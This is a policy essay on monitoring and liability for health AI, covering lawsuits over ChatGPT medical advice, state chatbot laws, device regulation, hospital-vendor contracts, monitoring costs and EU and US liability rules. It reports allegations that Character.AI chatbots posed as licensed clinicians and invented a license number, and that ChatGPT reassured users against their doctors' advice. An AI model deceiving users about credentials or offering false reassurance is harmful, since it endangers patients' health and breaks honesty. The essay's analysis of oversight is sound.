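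Common Sense Media tested Claude's default chat and Health mode using accounts for simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers mentioned self-harm, and stayed on the topic when they tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media found that Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, listen or refer someone elsewhere for help, and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health support.

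### What lawsuits reveal

Some of the most detailed public accounts of harm come from lawsuits. These accounts are one side's allegations, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them.

Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. His complaint, as summarized by ArentFox Schiff, alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, diagnosed him with a disorder of the nervous system, wrote him a recovery plan and repeatedly assured him that symptoms such as dizziness and tenderness in the groin were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, which his doctors allegedly attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. He had symptoms of the clot for six weeks, according to his lawyers' statement, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*.

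OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to a CBS News story reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026).

Two other suits concern drugs. The family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about doses and drug interactions. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes an October 2026 suit by David Rosenthal. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that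 he was hospitalized.

If Winters's account is accurate, a reviewer who read one reassuring answer about dizziness might find nothing wrong with it. Only someone who read weeks of messages would see the symptoms accumulate and recognize the danger. Developers who sample single responses would probably miss such a case, so they should also sample whole histories, at least for users who keep returning with the same complaint.

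Lawsuits are a slow and selective way to find faults. Winters sued a year after his emergency. The woman with diabetes, who recovered after one night in the hospital, would probably never sue, and she might not suspect the chatbot. But a court can order a company to hand over conversation logs and internal safety records, and no voluntary research program has gotten a company to do that.

### State laws on companion and mental health chatbots

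A few states require some monitoring, mainly for suicide risk. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could plausibly qualify. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

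That number will be hard to interpret. An operator could report few referrals because few of its users were in crisis, or because its detector missed most of those who were. The state would learn more if operators also reported how many users they had and how many missed crises a random check found.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, but it does not require regular reports. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots offers companies a defense against some claims if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must cover regular testing after release and give users a way to report harmful conversations.

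Other laws deal with chatbots that pose as professionals. California bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician, and Winters's suit relies partly on the state's rules about AI and health care licenses. None of these state laws would require a developer to count or report wrong insulin doses.

### Options for assigning the duty

#### Treating health features as devices

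Complaint handling, reporting deadlines and a regulator that can demand corrections are missing here, but device law already provides them. A feature that reads a patient's lab results and medication list and explains what they mean for her does much the same job as some products that need clearance. The disclaimer does not change how much she relies on the answer. At the FDA's meeting, Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient asked the agency to regulate AI companions as devices. Another speaker, Diana Zuckerman, objected to distinguishing wellness tools from devices, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

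A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which sells a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, replied that existing rules are enough for low-risk wellness products. His company would benefit from that policy, but deciding how much of a chatbot to regulate is a serious problem even for regulators who want to act. If the FDA regulated only ChatGPT's health feature, OpenAI could disconnect the medical records, and people would keep asking the same questions in the ordinary chat. If the FDA regulated all of ChatGPT, an update meant to improve its coding could count as a change to a medical device.

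Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that a company might cite FDA authorization in its defense when injured people seek compensation. Medical device law seems best suited to chatbots that offer treatment and to features that recommend a specific change in medication.

#### A duty on developers whatever the purpose

A duty that applied to any widely used chatbot would avoid the boundary problem, and it would fall on the one party that has the conversations. The EU has gone part of the way by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. For health, a developer with more than a certain number of users could have to:

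- publish the actual rate of serious errors in a random sample of health conversations, along with the method
- search for users who describe being hurt after following an answer, and report serious cases and near misses to a health regulator
- repeat a fixed set of emergency and dosing tests after every model update
- let independent clinicians check a sample of its judgments

Privacy is the main objection to requiring developers to monitor these conversations. People may confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else reads what they write, and some would stop asking about an overdose or an abortion if they feared the conversation would be reported. Automated screening would limit how many conversations human reviewers read, and the regulator would rarely need a user's name. OpenAI deletes synced medical data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source, so the developer would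 also need a lawful way to preserve evidence in a serious case. The duty could not cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company has the logs.

The developer would still not know most outcomes, but it could ask users about them. A day after a conversation about insulin, it could use ChatGPT to ask a random sample of consenting users whether they took the dose and whether they needed medical help. The answers would be incomplete, since someone in the hospital may not reply, but they would provide a first estimate of how often advice leads to harm.

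#### Relying on consumer protection law

Consumer protection agencies can pursue any company that misleads or unfairly harms customers, without first deciding whether its chatbot is a medical device. They can do so even if the product did not exist when legislators wrote the law. Florida's attorney general has filed a complaint against OpenAI under a consumer protection statute. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a license number.

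Agencies can also demand information before anyone sues. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. A similar inquiry into health advice could obtain the error rates that developers leave out of their announcements, but a single inquiry would not cover later changes to the models. Consumer law is also poorly suited to honest mistakes, because a wrong insulin dose is not obviously deceptive if the developer has warned that its chatbot can be wrong.

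#### Leaving the field open

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health have no easy alternative, because they may lack insurance, live far from a clinic or have a question at two in the morning. OpenAI had physicians write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and access to the internet, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. If a new duty made developers so cautious that their chatbots refused to discuss symptoms, some people would lose good advice and others would delay care. However, the Oxford trial gives this view little support, since people with chatbots were no better at choosing what to do than people who looked things up in the usual way, and were worse at working out what might be wrong.

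Gounder reports a much stronger claim from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." OpenAI's study does not show this. The company ran the comparison itself, and the panel judged written answers, not what patients did after reading them. Even a well-informed answer would not help the woman with diabetes if it relied on an old prescription.

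The benefits of access are a good reason to let chatbots answer health questions. Because a developer can publish its error rate without refusing any questions, those benefits are a weaker argument against counting mistakes. Following up with real users would be the best way to show whether chatbots help as many people as their supporters believe.

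## Dividing the duty: who can correct a fault, who pays and who is liable

When a person uses a chatbot at home, only the developer can monitor the answers. In a hospital, several organizations each have part of the evidence and part of the control, so many recent proposals divide the monitoring among them.

### Splitting the work by layer

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, written mostly by Google employees, assigns monitoring of drift and technical stability to a product's developer, and monitoring of safety in the clinical workflow to the organization that adopts it. For consumer products, the adopting organization monitors user safety and how people use the product. The findings of both the developer and the adopting organization should inform the next version.

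The best argument for this split is that each party does the monitoring it has the information to do. The maker of an AI scribe can test each update on thousands of recordings, while the hospital can see how doctors use the drafts and what happens to patients. If either party did all the monitoring, the other would have to hand over large amounts of audio or health records.

The split works less well for a chatbot used at home, which has no adopting organization. Nobody is responsible for half the duty unless the developer takes on both halves. Google also has an interest in leaving the clinical half to its customers, although hospitals hold most of the outcome data. The paper acknowledges that separate data stores may limit monitoring and that the industry still has to define shared responsibilities and costs.

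Other proposals divide the duty differently. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) assigns developers more of the clinical testing. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop, assigns hospitals more of the technical work. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* mainly divides responsibility for harm.

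| Proposal | Developer or product maker | Hospital or clinician | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* | Tracks drift and stability | Hospital checks safety in the workflow | Independent validation, by bodies still to be chosen |
| *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* | Tests accuracy, unsafe advice and security continuously, along with health care platforms | Hospital discloses AI use, assigns reviewers and lets patients question outputs | None named |
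| *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* | Supplies the system and an interface for monitoring it | Hospital or academic center runs the monitoring platform | Regulators set expectations; data stewards control access |
| *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* | Takes responsibility once someone demonstrates a defect in the design or an update | Clinician is responsible day to day | A no-fault fund covers the remaining cases |

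The proposals differ on who should run continuous monitoring, which is probably the most expensive job. Under the surgical proposal, responsibility passes to the vendor only after someone demonstrates a defect, which a surgeon without the model's logs could rarely do.

### A duty that belongs to everyone

If everyone shares a duty, each party may assume another is doing the work. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States. Nearly all knew that models can degrade, but the researchers found no well-resourced plan for maintaining the models.

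The experts often said someone else should do the monitoring. One computer scientist said it was not a machine learning researcher's job, thought old software already overwhelmed the hospital's IT team, and concluded that no existing role was a natural fit. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to playing soccer with only a goalkeeper. Another interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice.

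The sample is small, every interviewee does some academic research, and much of the discussion concerned older predictive models. But general-purpose models add at least one more company to the chain, so the problem is probably worse for them. With the scribe, a pharmacist might correct the "40" and assume the vendor tracks such errors. The vendor, having received no complaint, might assume the notes are fine, and the model developer would see nothing unusual in its traffic.

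One remedy is to name a single responsible person. An interviewee pointed to CLIA, the American laboratory rules, which make the director of each certified hospital laboratory its single point of contact. The director can delegate tasks but has to file reports.

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, developers of general-purpose models must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules apply within one company, but a hospital and its vendor could make similar arrangements in their contract.

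A person named as responsible still needs evidence, and according to Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, developers often hold the logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure. The law firm's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* adds that few vendor agreements contain proper monitoring requirements. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that contracts require notice of important changes, access to version histories and audit logs, and deadlines for investigating and fixing problems. It also recommends giving hospitals the right to pause the tool or, where feasible, return to an earlier version.

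For the AI scribe, a contract could make the product maker responsible for following up dosing errors. The steps might look like this, with time limits chosen only for illustration:

1. A named hospital pharmacist reports each wrong dose to the product maker within two working days, and adds what happened to the patient.
2. The product maker retrieves the recording, draft and model version, which it must keep for 90 days, and explains the cause within ten working days.
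3. If the fault could affect other customers, the product maker warns them and tells the model developer.
4. The developer gives 30 days' notice of any update, and the product maker repeats its dosing tests before switching.
5. If the product maker misses a deadline, the hospital may suspend the scribe and stop paying for it.

The deadlines matter because they show when someone has failed to act. If the pharmacist hears nothing after ten working days, she knows that the product maker has not done its part.

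Privacy terms could hinder vendors' monitoring. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) suggests that health organizations consider barring vendors from using prompts, outputs or usage data to benchmark or improve models, unless the contract expressly permits it. That protects patients, but a vendor that cannot test its AI scribe on real notes cannot do its share of the monitoring, so the contract should expressly permit safety checks.

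### Who can correct the fault

Only the developer can retrain the underlying model, but retraining is often not the quickest or even the right correction. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a fault at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that uses an AI scribe. After a template change, the accuracy of the scribe's diagnosis-code documentation fell from 79% to 35%, and the monitoring team noticed. Retraining the model would probably not have addressed the cause. UW Health instead redesigned the template, gave targeted training and changed how it introduced new users to the tool.

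For the insulin error, the choices would be:

| Correction | Who can make it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace the model | Model developer | May take a long time and alter other products |
| Flag any dose that differs from the current prescription | Product maker | Misses errors when the prescription on file is also wrong |
| Move the microphone, change the template or retrain staff | Hospital | Does not help other hospitals if the model is at fault |
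| Stop using the scribe | Hospital | Doctors must write their own notes again |

Withdrawing an AI tool creates work. Wang and Wang cite a survey of NHS sites that had lost an AI tool for chest X-rays. Staff reported a logistical burden, although only 21.4% of those surveyed replied. A government hospital in Southeast Asia shut down its information chatbot in February 2025, 14 months after launch, because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems. Its managers had time to plan the change. A hospital that discovers wrong insulin doses in its AI scribe's notes may have to switch the scribe off the same afternoon, so it needs to have a fallback ready beforehand.

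### What monitoring costs

There are few good cost figures. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI. Only 28% of the evaluations reported the cost of introducing the system, and 57% reported the cost of running it. A study in Taiwan covered three hospitals that used a language model to draft nursing handovers. It reported generative AI operating costs of $1,871 to $2,464 a month and estimated that the tool saved 474 to 981 hours of nurses' time a month. The study did not measure the cost of monitoring.

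Staff time probably costs more than computing. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* modeled the costs of a tool that predicts which cancer patients will need urgent care. The budget included a quarter-time nurse to handle alerts, a second post at half time, and separate yearly costs for technical audits, updates and training. These figures were assumptions, because the hospital had not yet deployed the tool.

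A rough calculation for the scribe supports the same conclusion. In the *Artificial Authority* experiment, physicians took about ten minutes to evaluate each summary. At that speed, a hospital would need about 33 hours of skilled work to review 200 notes a month. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $3,300 a month, more than the Taiwanese hospitals' reported operating costs. If an AI judge screened all 2,000 notes and left 60 for a person to read, the human review would cost about $1,000, plus the cost of running and checking the judge.

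A vendor can add the cost of monitoring to its price. An American hospital has less room to pass costs on, because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays a largely fixed amount for each admission. Clinicians may do the monitoring on unpaid time. If nobody monitors the models, patients suffer the resulting injuries.

Hospitals often justify an AI scribe by the time it saves, but saving time may not free up money for monitoring. Wang and Wang point out that saved time cuts spending only if it changes something like overtime, staffing or the number of patients seen. A doctor who goes home 20 minutes earlier is better off, but the hospital has no extra money to pay a pharmacist to do the monitoring.

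Hospitals also have a clearer financial reason to track how much a tool is used than to track its errors. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that UW Health set 48% as the minimum acceptable rate of scribe use and used it to help decide who got a license. A hospital can save money immediately by reclaiming an unused license, but its accounts don't show the overdoses it prevented. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that monitoring after release is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory.

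### Europe's new product liability rules

Liability can change these incentives by making the party that causes an injury pay for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It applies through each member state's national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

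The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud or is offered free as part of a business. Its introductory text says that companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new directive's most important change for monitoring is that this defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates itself or through another company, or if it consents to someone else's updates.

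Suppose an update to the underlying model makes the scribe write "40" for "fourteen", and a patient has a seizure. The product maker probably could not defend itself by saying that the scribe worked well when it went on sale. The model developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proved that the fault lay in the scribe's design or in the product maker's instructions. The patient could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. Product makers therefore have a strong reason to demand notice of updates.

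The companies would owe the patient the same amount even though the doctor signed the note without noticing the error. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the companies' liability, although the patient's own fault can. This weakens the common vendor defense that a clinician was supposed to check the draft.

The directive mostly doesn't cover hospitals, but a hospital can count as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A European hospital that built its own version of Duke's Scout could therefore face the same claims as a company.

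Chatbots are a harder case, because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed wrong health advice. A developer could argue that "take 40 units" is also only information. The woman who took the insulin could reply that the defect is in the chatbot's software, which is a product. Her argument seems stronger if the chatbot reads her records and tailors the dose to her, but this will remain uncertain until a court decides.

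In 2025, the EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against organizations that use AI. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the center-right says the AI Act is enough. For now, a patient who blames a hospital for poor monitoring must rely on national law.

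### American malpractice law and contracts

In the United States, a patient can sue a doctor for malpractice if the doctor failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would. Signing a note with a dose of 40 units without reading it would be hard to defend. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as choosing a tool carelessly or failing to supervise its use.

Claims against the vendor are less certain. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, and a patient may need to show that a safer design was feasible. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) conclude that plaintiffs may struggle even to assert their claims until the law adapts. Pending lawsuits against OpenAI may clarify how the law applies to chatbots.

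Contracts often push more of the risk onto hospitals and doctors. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* reports that vendors typically present their products as only tools and try to disclaim liability for how customers use them. According to Physicians Practice (2026), broad disclaimers are standard, and many medical practices sign without clear answers about who is liable for a clinical error. Mello and Guha advise health care organizations to negotiate these terms carefully, which is easier for large organizations.

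Developers' standard terms protect them from users too. Chua, McMahon and Kos (2026), in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, compared the terms for several chatbots:

| Company | Most it agrees to pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Google | $500 or 125% of 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |

A $100 cap on liability would cover only a small fraction of the cost of a night in an American hospital. Some courts might refuse to apply the cap to a serious injury, but it could still discourage a patient from suing. The European directive does not let a company use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Chua and colleagues want developers, health care providers and health systems to share liability, so that consumers no longer bear nearly all the risk.

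These American rules match liability poorly with control over the model. The doctor and the hospital are the easiest to sue, but they cannot retrain the model and may not have its logs. The developer can retrain it and access the logs, but has the strongest contractual protection.

### Does looking for faults increase the risk?

Owens and colleagues argue that health care institutions can benefit from not knowing about failures, because courts do not always hold them liable for harm they say they knew nothing about. An internal report that the scribe confuses "fourteen" with "forty" would be damaging evidence if the hospital kept using the scribe unchanged.

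This worry is realistic because a hospital that finds a fault can face more claims even though it prevents injuries. Suppose a dosing fault injures ten patients a year, and one in ten ever learns the cause and makes a claim. A hospital that never checks for faults would face about one claim a year. A hospital that fixes the fault after two injuries and tells both patients would prevent the other eight injuries but could face two claims.

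Monitoring also has legal advantages. A hospital that never checked a risky tool may appear negligent, especially now that the Joint Commission advises hospitals to monitor AI. Mello and Guha recommend matching the amount of monitoring to each tool's liability risk. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective, and federal law protects much of what hospitals report to patient safety organizations. A hospital faces the greatest legal risk if it finds a serious fault and does nothing.

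European law gives manufacturers less reason to stay ignorant of defects. A company can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but not just because the company was unaware of it. A recall or an improved version does not by itself prove that the old product was defective. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. The same presumption applies if a product lacks logging that the law requires.

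Even these rules work only if an injured patient suspects the software and brings a claim. The woman who thinks she skipped dinner will not sue the maker of the scribe. A regulator that can penalize a company or hospital for failing to monitor can act without waiting for her to suspect the software.
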